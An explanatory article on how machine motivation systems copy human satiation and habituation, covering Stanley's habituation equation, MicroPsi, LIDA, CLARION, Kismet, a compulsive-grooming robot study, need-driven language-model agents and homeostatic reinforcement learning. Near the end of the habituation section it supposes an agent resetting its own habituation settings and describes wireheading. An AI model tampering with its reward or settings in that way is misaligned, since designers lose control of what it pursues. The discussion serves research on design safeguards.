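# Artificial motivation systems modelled on human ones: habituation, satiation and runaway desire

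## Motivation, satiation and habituation

An artificial motivation system is the part of a machine that gives some actions priority over others. A robot left alone in a building for a week needs some internal quantity to choose, at any moment, whether to charge its battery, explore, get on with a job or stand still. A calculator doesn't need a motivation system because a person decides what it does next.

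The simplest such quantity is a single want with no upper limit. Suppose the robot scores points only for cleaning corridors, one per metre. It will clean all night, including floors that are already spotless (if those count), and charge its battery only because a flat battery means fewer metres. Everything else in the building affects its behaviour only as a means to cleaning or as an obstacle. People, by contrast, usually stop eating when they are full and tire of a favourite song after playing it many times. Some designers have tried to copy this by giving machines several needs that can be filled and activities that become less appealing with repetition. A *check* is any mechanism that weakens a desire as the agent acts on it. A *runaway desire* is a want that keeps growing, or keeps control of behaviour, because no check stops it.

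### Reward, needs and set points

Many machines learn to act by *reinforcement learning*. The learning machine (the "agent") receives a number, the *reward*, after acting, and learns by trial which actions bring the most reward. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) gives the usual formal version, in which the reward depends on the agent's state before the action, the action itself and the resulting state. The agent looks for the way of acting that yields the largest total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less.

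Under that definition, the same state, action and result give the same reward on the thousandth occasion as on the first. If a designer wants the reward to fall with repetition, the state has to include something that changes as the agent acts, and a need is an obvious candidate.

A *need* (or *drive*) is an internal variable that creates pressure to act when it departs from its *set point*, which is a target value or range. Moerland and colleagues justify giving machines such needs by comparing a robot's energy level to a person's blood sugar, and damage to its parts to injury. The variable rises when the agent consumes the right resource and falls slightly with every other action. For example, a battery that starts at its set point of 100 might lose 1 with each action away from the charger and gain 10 with each charge. After 60 actions it stands at 40. The gap of 60 is the pressure to charge,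 and six charges close it.

Designers often use several needs. An early robot by Gadanho and Hallam, which Moerland and colleagues describe, had a hunger that rose when it lacked resources, a pain that rose with collisions, a restlessness that rose when it made no progress and a temperature that rose with heavy use of the motors. When several gaps are open at once, the most pressing can govern behaviour until it shrinks and another overtakes it. This easy switching between goals is the main reason for the interest in such designs. (Some of them go further and define the reward itself as the reduction in the distance between needs and set points, which makes it a *homeostatic reward*.)

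### Two ways for a pull to weaken

In *satiation*, an activity becomes less appealing because the agent has met the need behind it. After a hungry person eats a bowl of rice, a second bowl is less appealing. In *habituation*, repetition weakens the response to a stimulus or activity, and the response recovers after a pause. A favourite song becomes dull by the tenth play in a row, even though it has met no bodily need, and is enjoyable again a week later.

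Satiation and habituation are hard to tell apart when the reward is food or water. A rat that drinks becomes less thirsty, but it also tastes the same thing repeatedly. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, avoided this problem by using a reward that the animal doesn't consume. Their rats poked their snouts into a hole to turn on a light for five seconds. They poked most often in the first six minutes of a half-hour session, and then the rate declined. Rats that got the light on every poke also poked less than rats that got it about once every six minutes, the reverse of the usual result with hungry animals working for food.

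Tiredness could explain a decline like that, so the group ran two further tests. In one, they moved the light from the front of the chamber to the rear halfway through an hour's session, and the rats started poking more again. In the other, they left the light where it was and played a loud warbling tone for six minutes, and the rats poked more for the light while the tone lasted. If the rats had just been tired, their poking should not have increased in either test. Lloyd and colleagues also describe a human version, in which people clicked on a square for food, pictures or remarks such as "good job". Once their clicking had fallen below a third of its starting rate, the experimenters changed something, such as the reward or the colour of the screen, and 89 per cent of those who experienced a change clicked faster.

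The distinction matters to a designer because satiation and habituation fail under different conditions. If the robot is plugged into a dead socket, its battery stays low, so satiation never occurs, and a robot with no other check could stay there indefinitely. Habituation to the socket would eventually make it leave. But habituation does not depend on whether the need is met, so it could also make the robot leave a working charger with its battery at 30 per cent.

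### The standard features of habituation

In 1966 the psychologists Thompson and Spencer reviewed the animal literature and listed nine features of habituation. The list has held up well. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin et al., 2009) substantially changed only a few entries and added a tenth, for habituation that lasts hours, days or weeks.

Repetition lowers the response, usually fast at first and then more slowly, towards a steady level. The response recovers when the stimulus stops for a while. Novelty also restores it in two ways, both seen in the rats. A different stimulus gets a fresh response of its own, and an interruption can revive the response to the old stimulus, which is called dishabituation. *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis* (2000) uses this recovery to distinguish habituation from fatigue, since changing the stimulus does not restore a tired muscle. The decline also spreads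 to similar stimuli, but only to a limited extent.

Habituation to one stimulus can weaken the response to a similar one, but the effect may not be equal in both directions. *A Neural Model of Synaptic Plasticity Underlying Short-term and Long-term Habituation* (Wang, 1994) models an experiment by Ewert and Kehl on toads, which turn towards small moving shapes as if they were prey. The shapes were a triangle and its mirror image. Toads habituated to the left-pointing triangle still responded readily to the right-pointing one, but toads habituated to the right-pointing triangle hardly responded to the left-pointing one.

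In *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026) treat only the decline in response and its later recovery as necessary features of habituation. They find both in flies, in single-celled pond creatures and in a simple electronic circuit. One optional feature is that responses to weak stimuli habituate faster than responses to strong ones, and very intense stimuli may produce no visible decline. In a machine with this feature, habituation might not restrain the strongest desires.

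### Stanley's equation

Several of the robots and models in this field use an equation that Stanley published in 1976:

$$\tau \frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha\,(y_0 - y) - S$$

Here $y$ is the current pull of a stimulus or activity, and $y_0$ is its value when fully rested. (In Stanley's model, $y$ was the strength of a synapse, a connection between nerve cells.) $S$ is the stimulus, which in the simplest case is 1 during the activity and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha(y_0 - y)$ raises $y$ back toward $y_0$, more strongly the further it has fallen, and $-S$ lowers it. A larger time constant $\tau$ makes $y$ change more slowly.

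If the stimulus stays on, the pull falls until the two pushes balance. That happens when $\alpha(y_0 - y) = S$, so the pull settles at

$$y = y_0 - \frac{S}{\alpha}.$$

In a robot experiment of 2000, Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro, in *Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation*, used $\alpha = 1.05$, $y_0 = 1$ and $S = 1$, which gives a floor of $1 - 1/1.05$, or about 0.048. On the way down, the pull at time $t$ is $y_0 - (S/\alpha)(1 - e^{-\alpha t/\tau})$. When the stimulus stops, the remaining gap shrinks by the factor $e^{-\alpha t/\tau}$. With $\tau = 20$, a stimulus that stays on for 60 units of time, goes off for 40 and comes back on gives these values:

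| Time | Stimulus | Pull $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | switches on | 1.00 |
| 20 | on | 0.38 |
| 40 | on | 0.16 |
| 60 | switches off | 0.09 |
| 80 | off | 0.68 |
| 100 | switches on again | 0.89 |
| 120 | on | 0.34 |

The pause restores most of the pull but not all of it, so 20 units lower it to 0.34 in the second bout, compared with 0.38 in the first.

If $x = y_0 - y$ is the amount of pull lost so far, Stanley's equation becomes $\tau\,dx/dt = S - \alpha x$, which describes a leaky tank that stimulation fills and time drains. Smart and colleagues arrive at the same structure by looking for the simplest system that can both decline and recover. A memory of recent stimulation that drains over time works, if the response weakens as the memory fills. A response that fades by the clock fails because it keeps fading after the stimulus has stopped. A plain count of repetitions also fails, and *A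 Real-Time Novelty Detector for a Mobile Robot* rejects this option partly because it allows no forgetting.

Stanley's equation has known faults. Wang points out that the pull becomes negative if $S$ is too large compared with $\alpha$. Wang's own version avoids this by multiplying the stimulus by $y$, so that the downward push weakens as the pull shrinks. Stanley's equation also reverses the effect of intensity, because a larger $S$ gives a lower floor, whereas animals habituate most to weak stimuli. Smart and colleagues reproduce the animal pattern only by adding a component that compresses strong inputs before they reach the memory.

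### What a check depends on

To apply the equation, a designer must decide what counts as the same activity, because that determines when $S$ is on. In the robot built by Marsland and colleagues, a grid of 100 artificial neurons determined this. The robot followed a corridor wall, taking readings from 16 sonar sensors, and each reading went to the neuron whose stored pattern it most resembled. That neuron's output habituated quickly ($\tau = 3.33$), its immediate neighbours' outputs habituated slowly ($\tau = 14.3$), and the rest did not change. The total novelty signal over ten metres of corridor fell from 9.17 on the first run to 0.30 on the sixth. When the experimenters then opened a door, the signal rose to 1.44, with the burst at the doorway, and after two more learning runs it fell to 0.01.

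They also moved the trained robot to a second, similar corridor, where the signal was 3.38. A robot that had trained in a large open space scored 27.09 in the same corridor. Habituation had carried over because the grid sorted most of the new readings into old categories. A coarser grid would have carried more across, perhaps including habituation to things the robot ought to notice. In a motivation system, categories that are too fine are a worse mistake than categories that are too coarse, because a cleaning robot that habituates to corridor 3 but treats corridor 4 as a new activity can keep cleaning as long as there are new corridors. A robot that learns to vary its route slightly can also keep cleaning. Habituation may depend on surroundings as well. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that animals sometimes habituate to a stimulus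 only in the place where they met it.

The balance between the fall and the recovery also affects how much time an agent spends on an activity. Suppose an agent with the values in the table can choose a second activity whose pull stays at 0.4. It keeps to the first activity for about 19 units of time, until that activity's pull has also dropped to 0.4, and then alternates between the two. Stanley's equation determines the proportions, because over a long period the average pull of the first activity must equal $y_0 - dS/\alpha$, where $d$ is the share of time that the agent spends on it. For an average of 0.4, that share is 63 per cent. Habituation therefore limits the share of time the agent spends on the first activity without ending its desire for it.

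If the first activity starts at a pull of 10 and nothing else changes, its floor is $10 - 0.95$, or about 9.05, and the agent never switches to the rival at 0.4. The agent has a runaway desire even though the habituation mechanism works exactly as before. Habituation prevents this only if the floor lies below the pull of the alternatives, and a designer who tunes the constants for wants of ordinary strength has no guarantee that it will for a want that turns out to be ten times stronger.

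Recovery can go wrong too. Smart and colleagues describe devices made of nickel oxide whose response to pulses of hydrogen declines with repetition and does not return during the experiment unless someone applies a counter-stimulus, such as a pulse of ozone. An agent built that way would lose interest in each activity once and for all, including the ones it needs. Marsland's team in fact switched recovery off in their robot, which is sensible for inspecting corridors and would be a poor way to run a motivation system. Evolution has not settled on one right setting either: when researchers fitted a model of this type to more than a hundred individual flies, the habituation rates differed widely from fly to fly. (Relative speeds matter just as much for an *opponent process*, a slower, opposite reaction that follows a pleasure or pain and builds up with repetition.)

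All of this assumes that the constants stay as the designer set them. An agent that can reach its own settings could reset $y$ to $y_0$, shrink $S$, or relabel an old activity as a new one, and a strong enough desire would give it a motive to do so. Drugs can change such settings in animals. Lloyd and colleagues report that nicotine and methamphetamine slow rats' habituation to the light, and human drug addiction raises the same problem in an animal that can seek out the drug itself. The extreme case is *wireheading*, which means obtaining reward by altering the reward signal or its inputs, without doing what the designer meant the reward to encourage. A cleaning robot that only resets its own habituation is not wireheading, since it still has to clean the corridor to get its reward, but it no longer has any reason to stop.

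## Cognitive architectures driven by needs: Psi, MicroPsi and LIDA

A *cognitive architecture* is a design for a whole mind that specifies how perception, memory, motivation and action work together. Soar and ACT-R, two of the oldest, model how an agent pursues a goal but not where the goal comes from. The Psi theory of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner starts with motivation. It gives an agent five basic human needs and treats perception, memory and planning as means of satisfying them. *PSI* (2013) presents the theory as a formal computational architecture. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach developed the theory into an architecture called MicroPsi, in which the checks on desire are easy to locate.

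### MicroPsi's needs

In *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, Bach sorts the needs into three groups. The physical ones include food, water and the avoidance of injury. Survival is not on the list because an agent that stays fed and uninjured will usually survive.

The social needs are affiliation and what Bach calls internal legitimacy, or honour. Affection and acceptance from others satisfy the need for affiliation, and rejection or reproach increases it. Others can therefore reward an agent for cooperating without giving it anything of material value. Honour depends on whether the agent follows norms it has absorbed. Later versions of MicroPsi add social needs such as status and nurturing (reducing another's suffering).

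The cognitive needs are competence, uncertainty reduction and aesthetics, which is a need for order and for certain kinds of stimuli. The agent's competence rises when it succeeds and falls when it fails. The agent keeps a running average of its successes and failures at everything it does, and uses this "general competence" to decide how much risk to take. It reduces uncertainty by identifying an object completely, or by making a prediction that comes true, even an unpleasant one.

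### From a deficit to an action

A need in MicroPsi works like a leaking tank. It has a weight (its importance relative to other needs), a gain and a loss (how strongly good and bad events affect it) and a decay (how fast it drains by itself). In a version of MicroPsi for conversational agents, the level $v$ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is full, and a need with weight $\omega$ produces an *urge* of strength

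$$\text{urge} = \omega\,(1 - v)^2.$$

Squaring the deficit makes the urge very small when the deficit is small. With a weight of 1, a need at 0.9 produces an urge of 0.01, and a need at 0.5 produces an urge of 0.25.

A separate quantity, urgency, covers weak needs with a deadline. It grows with the square of the fraction of a time window that has passed. If the window is an hour and the kitchen closes in 15 minutes, the urgency of eating is $0.75^2$, or about 0.56, even for an agent that isn't very hungry. The agent also multiplies the reward it expects from an event by its certainty that the event will happen and by its skill at bringing it about, and gives less weight to events that are further off. A very hungry agent with no prospect of food can therefore act on a milder need that it can easily satisfy.

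An agent that always followed its strongest urge could switch constantly between motives. MicroPsi prevents this with a selection threshold, which another motive must exceed the current one by to replace it. The table shows a simulated agent that needs food and company, with equal weights and equal chances of success. The urges follow MicroPsi's formula, and the other constants are illustrative. Each step spent eating or talking adds 0.10 to the need it serves, while the other need loses 0.05. The threshold is 0.10.

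| Step | Food: level (urge) | Company: level (urge) | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 (0.36) | 0.50 (0.25) | eats |
| 1 | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.45 (0.30) | keeps eating |
| 2 | 0.60 (0.16) | 0.40 (0.36) | switches to talking |
| 3 | 0.55 (0.20) | 0.50 (0.25) | keeps talking |
| 4 | 0.50 (0.25) | 0.60 (0.16) | keeps talking |
| 5 | 0.45 (0.30) | 0.70 (0.09) | switches to eating |

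Without the threshold, the agent would switch at every step, which does no harm if the food and the company are in the same room. But if walking between them takes one step, during which both needs lose 0.05, the agent without a threshold spends half its time walking, and each need falls by 0.05 per round. The agent with the threshold settles into bouts of three steps, and each need rises by 0.05 per round.

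A threshold that is too high is worse than none. With weights of 1, no urge can exceed 1, so a threshold of 1 would leave the agent eating for ever. MicroPsi raises the threshold when the current goal is strong and urgent and lowers it when general competence is low. At the dead socket described earlier, each failure to charge lowers the agent's competence and makes it easier to distract, so it may leave even without habituation.

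### Learning, and where the check acts

A rise in a need's level produces a pleasure signal, and a fall produces a displeasure signal. The agent multiplies the signal by the need's weight and uses the result to learn which situations and actions to seek or avoid. When the need for food is full, at a level of 1, the agent has no urge to eat. Eating also produces no pleasure signal, because the level cannot rise any further, so satiation affects both choice and learning.

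This kind of satiation copes well with a strong desire. Suppose food has ten times the weight of company. If the urge for company stands at 0.36, then, leaving the threshold aside, company wins once food reaches about 0.81. The weight multiplies the deficit, so the urge for food falls to zero when the deficit does, whereas under Stanley's equation the agent never left an activity with ten times the usual pull.

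All this assumes that the activity fills the need faster than it drains. Otherwise the urge never goes away. Bach uses the same rate of decay to model personality. Fast decay of affiliation gives an extravert, who needs constant company, and high loss and decay for competence and certainty give a neurotic agent, prone to anxiety. This scheme has no sharp line between a sociable agent and one that can never get enough company. In MicroPsi, anticipating an event can also fill a need, though usually less than the event itself does. If a designer set that effect too high, the agent would satisfy its needs by anticipating events instead of acting to bring them about.

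MicroPsi has satiation but no habituation, because none of Bach's parameters records how often the agent has done something. An agent could satisfy its need for affiliation by telling the same person the same joke every day, as long as the person kept laughing. Repetition may even be rewarding, because each laugh the agent correctly predicts also reduces uncertainty.

There is little evidence that MicroPsi resembles human motivation. Bach's personality model ran only in simple simulations with several agents. Later work labelled the motivational events in videos of human actors, fed the labels to the model and displayed the resulting needs and emotions in real time. This shows that the model can produce a plausible sequence of states when a person labels the events, but not that it can predict what people do.

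### Feelings in LIDA, drives in CLARION

LIDA, an architecture from Stan Franklin's research group, runs as a rapid series of cognitive cycles. In each cycle the agent perceives its situation, selects something to attend to and chooses an action. Franklin, Madl and colleagues define attention in *LIDA* as the process of bringing content to consciousness.

LIDA uses feelings, including emotions, to motivate its agents, whereas MicroPsi uses a table of needs with numerical levels. *Artificial Motivation for Cognitive Software Agents* (McCall, Franklin and colleagues, 2020) describes these feelings as part of the cognitive cycle, acting over several time scales. An alarm can trigger an immediate response. Appraisal evaluates the situation, appetence and aversion move the agent towards things or away from them, and deliberation allows it to plan. Feelings also let the agent compare different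 kinds of things, such as a meal and an escape route, on a common scale.

Satiation in such a system has to act through what the agent feels. After a meal, the agent would feel less hunger in the next cycles, and hunger would have less influence on its attention and actions. If the feeling did not track the state of the body, the agent would keep eating however full its stomach was. McCall and colleagues do not include habituation in their list of motivational capacities.

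CLARION, by the American cognitive scientist Ron Sun, separates drives from goals. Sun's *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* divides drives into low-level ones such as hunger, high-level ones that are mostly social, and derived ones that the agent acquires. The high-level drives include recognition, fairness and curiosity. Drives are implicit, and the agent uses them to generate explicit goals as situations arise. They also respond to opportunity, so an agent that is slightly more hungry than thirsty should drink first if water is nearby and no food is in sight.

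The goals have their own structure, which *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, by Wilson, Helie and Sun, describes as either a list or a stack. Satiation in CLARION therefore affects behaviour indirectly. A meal shrinks the deficit and weakens the drive, but the goal "find food" may remain, and the agent has to update its goals before its behaviour changes. None of Sun's types of drive weakens merely because the agent has repeated an activity.

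### Kismet's middle range

Cynthia Breazeal's robot Kismet, an expressive mechanical head built to interact with people, had both checks. *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (Berto, Costa and colleagues, 2023) explains that Kismet's needs included social contact and stimulation, and that each could be below, within or above a comfortable range. A need favoured positive emotions when it was within its range and negative ones when it was outside. Kismet expressed these emotions, so a person could see whether to play with it more or back off.

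A need with an upper limit restrains an agent more strongly than MicroPsi's tank does. Overstimulation motivated Kismet to stop, whereas a full tank only removes the MicroPsi agent's motive to continue.

Habituation affected Kismet's attention rather than its needs. The longer the robot looked at something, the less weight that thing had in the choice of where to look next. Kismet could therefore look away from a toy while its need for stimulation was still unmet, then look for something else to meet that need. Keeping habituation separate from needs suits a robot surrounded by toys and people.

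### A robot whose need could never be full

If a need is modelled as a tank, satiation fails when the tank can't register as full. Lewis, Fineberg and Cañamero (2019), in *A Robot Model of OC-Spectrum Disorders*, built this fault into a real robot to study compulsive behaviour. They started from a 1987 theory by Roger Pitman, which traces obsessive-compulsive disorder to a mismatch between what a person perceives and an internal target. In this theory, no action removes the mismatch, so a person might go on washing clean hands because they still seem dirty.

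The robot, an Elisa-3, is a wheeled disc five centimetres across. Its arena was a walled square of 80 by 80 centimetres, with two light patches on the floor where it could feed and two plastic pipes where it could groom by rubbing its sides. It had four internal variables, each running from 0 to 1,000: energy, physical integrity, and the condition of its simulated coat on the left and on the right. Energy and coat condition fell over time. Collisions lowered integrity, which otherwise slowly recovered. The robot died if energy or integrity reached zero, but a bad coat had no physical effect.

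Ten times a second, the robot calculated the strength of each motivation:

$$\text{motivation} = \text{deficit} \times (1 + 0.05 \times \text{cue}).$$

The cue, from 0 to 100, measured how strongly the robot sensed the relevant object. At a grooming post it could reach 100, which multiplied the motivation to groom by six. The strongest motivation normally controlled the robot, so the cue kept the robot at an activity it had started, much as MicroPsi's threshold does. The team chose the constant 0.05 in trials so that a healthy robot would persist long enough to survive.

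The experiment varied only the target for the coat. In one condition the target was 1,000, the highest value the coat could reach. In the others it was 1,100 or 1,200, so the robot perceived a deficit even when its coat was perfect. Each condition had 20 runs of up to six minutes.

| Target for the coat | Deaths | Time grooming | Time eating | Time with either side of the coat at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
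| 1,000 | 2 of 20 | 34.5% | 21.3% | 13.8% |
| 1,100 | 3 of 20 | 39.4% | 20.6% | 12.5% |
| 1,200 | 19 of 20 | 64.9% | 13.0% | 27.0% |

Of the 19 robots that died with the highest target, 17 ran out of energy while grooming a side that was already at 1,000. They often neglected the other side because its sensors could not detect the post and so gave them no extra motivation to turn around.

The robots with a target of 1,000 always stopped grooming before that side of the coat was perfect, because another need became stronger than the need to groom. Activities in this design usually end this way, and rarely because a need is fully satisfied. The unreachable target caused harm by raising the level that a competing need had to exceed.

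Lewis and colleagues calculate the point at which hunger can no longer win. With no food in sight, the motivation to feed equals the energy deficit, which cannot exceed 1,000. A robot with a perfect coat and a full cue has a grooming motivation of six times the excess in its target. Hunger therefore loses when

$$6\,(T - 1000) \ge 1000, \quad\text{or}\quad T \ge 1166.7.$$

At a target of 1,100 the grooming motivation is 600, and hunger overtakes it when energy drops below 400. At a target of 1,200 the motivation is 1,200, and hunger never overtakes it, which explains why deaths jumped between the two settings. The safe range therefore depends on a constant unrelated to the target. If the designers had doubled that constant from 0.05 to 0.10 to make the robot more persistent, the limit would have fallen to about 1,091, making a target of 1,100 unsafe.

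Rubbing against a post could damage the robot, and the loss of integrity could also have motivated it to move away. But grooming did too little damage for that to happen in time.

The 19 deaths demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often such faults would kill a robot, because the team picked the target of 1,200 after robots with that target frequently groomed until they died in informal trials. A target of 1,100, which was only slightly out of reach, may even have helped. On average, robots with that target kept their variables at healthier levels than those with a target of 1,000 and spent less time with a side of the coat at zero, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

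Habituation could have saved most of the robots that died grooming. If the cue had lost its effect after a long stay at the post, the grooming motivation at a target of 1,200 would have fallen from 1,200 to 200, and hunger would have exceeded it once energy fell below 800. At a target of 2,000, however, habituation would not have been enough, because the deficit without the cue is already 1,000, as large as the greatest possible hunger.

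A follow-up, *A Robot Model of Stress-Induced Compulsive Behavior* (Lewis and Cañamero, 2019), examined how stress can generate and maintain compulsive behaviour, and how preventing the compulsive response affects it. Stress is an influence that changes while the agent is running. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) adds other such influences to simulated animals that need energy and company, using signals modelled on the hormones cortisol and oxytocin to adjust how the animals regulate those needs. If such signals can alter the strength of a motivation, a designer can't rely on a single safe limit like 1,166.7 and has to test the whole range of conditions the agent might meet.

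### Language models with needs

Since 2024, several groups have given needs to agents built on large language models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced one such agent, D2A, in *Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy*. D2A has eleven desires, each with an expected level and a current value from 0 to 10. The values drop at random over time. The agent proposes several activities, evaluates how each would affect its desires, and selects one.

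*CitySim* (2025) uses a similar idea to simulate the residents of a city. Each resident has four needs, with scores from 0 to 1 that fall at a fixed rate. When several scores are below their thresholds, the resident attends to hunger first, then safety, tiredness and company, and a higher-priority need can interrupt a plan. This rule is cruder than MicroPsi's, because a resident whose hunger is only just below its threshold will seek food before company, however lonely it is. A resident that can never get enough to eat may therefore never spend time with friends.

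The more important difference from MicroPsi is how needs are satisfied. In CitySim the language model rates how an activity went and updates the scores, so satiation depends on whether it rates a meal as filling or a conversation as worthwhile. *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design* (2025) uses formulas for hunger and fatigue, and a language model to assess how events affect higher needs such as safety and belonging. This seems sensible, since there is no agreed formula for belonging. But it leaves the check on social desires to the same kind of system that generates the behaviour. If the model always rated conversations as slightly disappointing, the agent would have an unreachable target like the robot's.

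Researchers have mostly measured whether these agents behave plausibly. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o and human judges compare D2A with three other language-model agents (ReAct, BabyAGI and LLMob), and concluded that desires made the simulated activities more rational. *When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (2026) rebuilds CitySim's planning to evaluate how its residents move around. In this version, the model generates two to four candidate activities for a gap in the day and picks the one with the largest expected gain in satisfaction. The difference between plausible and realistic also matters for the needs, because a judge can find a day's schedule convincing without learning whether any desire would stop if its satisfaction failed to register.

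*Who and Where Am I?* (2026) tests whether an embodied agent can find ways to fulfil its desires, given what it believes about its surroundings. Without desires to guide its exploration, the agent could fulfil 91 per cent of individual desires, but all of a day's desires only 45 per cent of the time. Results improved when desires guided its exploration. The test does not measure how well anything restrains those desires.

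Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, object that D2A's desires exist as text in a prompt and do not rest on persistent deficits. This is a little unfair, since D2A does maintain running values. Their own design adapts MicroPsi's needs to conversation. The agent tries to keep competence, affiliation, nurturing and several other needs within acceptable ranges, so that it doesn't nurture endlessly like "some pathological caretaker". Their example meditation guide can choose to stay silent when that best serves its needs.

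The guide still has to perceive that the user feels better. If it kept misreading a calm person as distressed, its need to nurture would stay unmet, and it would go on offering comfort for much the same reason that the robot went on grooming.

Mikeda and Goertzel include another brake. The agent scores an action one goal at a time, taking the geometric mean of the considerations in favour and reducing the result for every objection. With a geometric mean, values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. An objection at full strength reduces that goal's contribution to zero, which they call "veto-like". But the agent then adds up the contributions of all its goals, so an objection entered only under legitimacy would leave the contribution from nurturing untouched. The designer would have to enter the objection under every goal to create a real veto. Mikeda and Goertzel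 have not yet built the complete system, so nobody has measured how well either brake works.

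## Reward as the relief of a need: homeostatic reinforcement learning

In MicroPsi, needs produce urges, and a separate pleasure signal teaches the agent which actions satisfy those needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, use a single quantity for both purposes. Their theory, first published in 2011, defines the reward for an action as the amount by which it brings the agent closer to its set points. Any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then learn from that reward.

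The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that animals learn to do whatever relieves a need, and his drive-reduction theory dominated research on motivation for the next two decades. One problem with the theory was that animals also work for things that relieve no need, such as a light that predicts food. Reinforcement learning solves this by passing value back from the meal to whatever reliably comes before it.

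### The drive function

The agent's internal state $H$ is a list of numbers $h_1, \dots, h_N$, such as its levels of food and water, and each has a set point $h_i^*$. The *drive* $D$ is a single number that measures how far the whole state is from the set points:

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

The theory leaves $n$ and $m$ open. If an outcome changes the internal state by $K$, its reward is the fall in drive:

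$$r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

Suppose an agent has one need, food, and its drive is the square of its deviation from the set point. It is 4 units short, and each meal supplies 2 units.

| Meal | Deviation before and after | Drive before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 short, 2 short | 16, 4 | 12 |
| Second | 2 short, 0 | 4, 0 | 4 |
| Third | 0, 2 over | 0, 4 | −4 |

The agent gets less reward from the second meal than from the first, which is satiation, and the third meal is a punishment. The designer doesn't have to add a rule for either effect. The punishment gives the agent a reason to stop, as overstimulation did for Kismet.

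The same arithmetic makes the agent prefer a certain meal to a gamble with the same average size. From a deficit of 4, a certain meal of 2 gives a reward of 12, while a coin toss between nothing and a meal of 4 gives 0 or 16, an average of 8. A meal of 10 would take the agent 6 past its set point and give a reward of −20. Keramati and Gutkin predict that reward in animals will also rise and then fall as the portion grows. Earlier models multiplied the size of the portion by the animal's hunger, so a larger portion always gave more reward.

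With several needs, the choice of $n$ and $m$ determines whether the needs interact. If the designer adds up the squared deviations, a meal brings the same reward however thirsty the agent is. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, a single need still gives the squares in the table, but thirst now reduces the reward from a meal. An agent that is 4 short of food and 3 short of water gets about 8.5 from its first meal instead of 12. Keramati and Gutkin chose this kind of drive function because animals' needs interact in a similar way. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

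### A ceiling on total reward

If $D_t$ is the drive at step $t$, the rewards over $T$ steps add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T.$$

This is a telescoping sum, in which every drive value between the first and the last cancels out. Because drive cannot be negative, the total reward can never exceed $D_0$, the starting drive. The agent in the table can earn at most 16, and it has earned 12 after its third meal.

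Keramati and Gutkin's agent receives negative rewards as its hunger returns. As its deficit grows from 0 to 4, these rewards total −16, and the two meals that close the gap give back 16. The rewards sum to zero over a day, so the agent can't gain by making itself hungry before it eats. Under the older rule, which multiplies hunger by portion size, the same two meals would give 8 and 4, and there would be no penalty for getting hungry. That agent would collect 12 a day, and could collect more by starving itself before dinner.

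Because the telescoping sum depends only on the start and the end, it also gives the agent no reason to prefer a quick route to the set point over a slow or dangerous one. Discounting fixes this by giving later rewards less weight. In the next table, each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as it would have one step earlier, and hunger doesn't grow by itself.

| Deficit over time | Rewards | Plain total | Discounted total |
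|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 12, 4 | 16 | 15.6 |
| 4, 4, 2, 0 | 0, 12, 4 | 16 | 14.0 |
| 4, 6, 4, 2, 0 | −20, 20, 12, 4 | 16 | 10.6 |

The general formula shows why. With a discount factor $\gamma$, each intermediate drive $D_t$ appears twice in the sum, once as $-\gamma^{t-1}D_t$ at the end of a step and once as $+\gamma^t D_t$ at the start of the next. The two no longer cancel exactly, and the total is

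$$D_0 - \gamma^{T-1}D_T - (1-\gamma)\big(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\big).$$

The term with $D_T$ vanishes if the agent ends at its set point. $D_0$ is already fixed when the agent starts choosing, so the only way to raise the total is to lower the discounted sum of later drives. The behaviour that earns the most reward is therefore also the behaviour that keeps the needs closest to their set points over time, which is Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem. Even with discounting, the total cannot exceed $D_0$, because every later term is subtracted from it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, proves this bound for any behaviour and any length of episode.

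The reviews published with Keramati and Gutkin's paper contain two good objections. One reviewer pointed out that the equivalence holds only inside the theory, because the definition of reward already assumes it. This is true, but it matters less to a designer than to a biologist, because a designer can choose the definition. Another reviewer thought that the model itself created the problem of the detours in the table. An animal that heats itself to 45°C dies before it can cool down, so discounting isn't needed to make this a bad route.

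In reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation of discounting, and added simulations of an agent that initially knows nothing about its body. It started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit at a time. In a million trials, it never went beyond 40 units. An agent that steps outwards and comes back has learned that the outward step was punishing, so it rarely gets far. But this protection depends on small steps and some luck. Among 100,000 such agents, the furthest reached 61 units, so at least one would have died if 50 had been fatal.

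### Anticipation, taste and dopamine

Hull's theory could not easily explain why animals act before they need anything. Keramati and Gutkin illustrate this with an experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, who gave rats a distinctive cue every day and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

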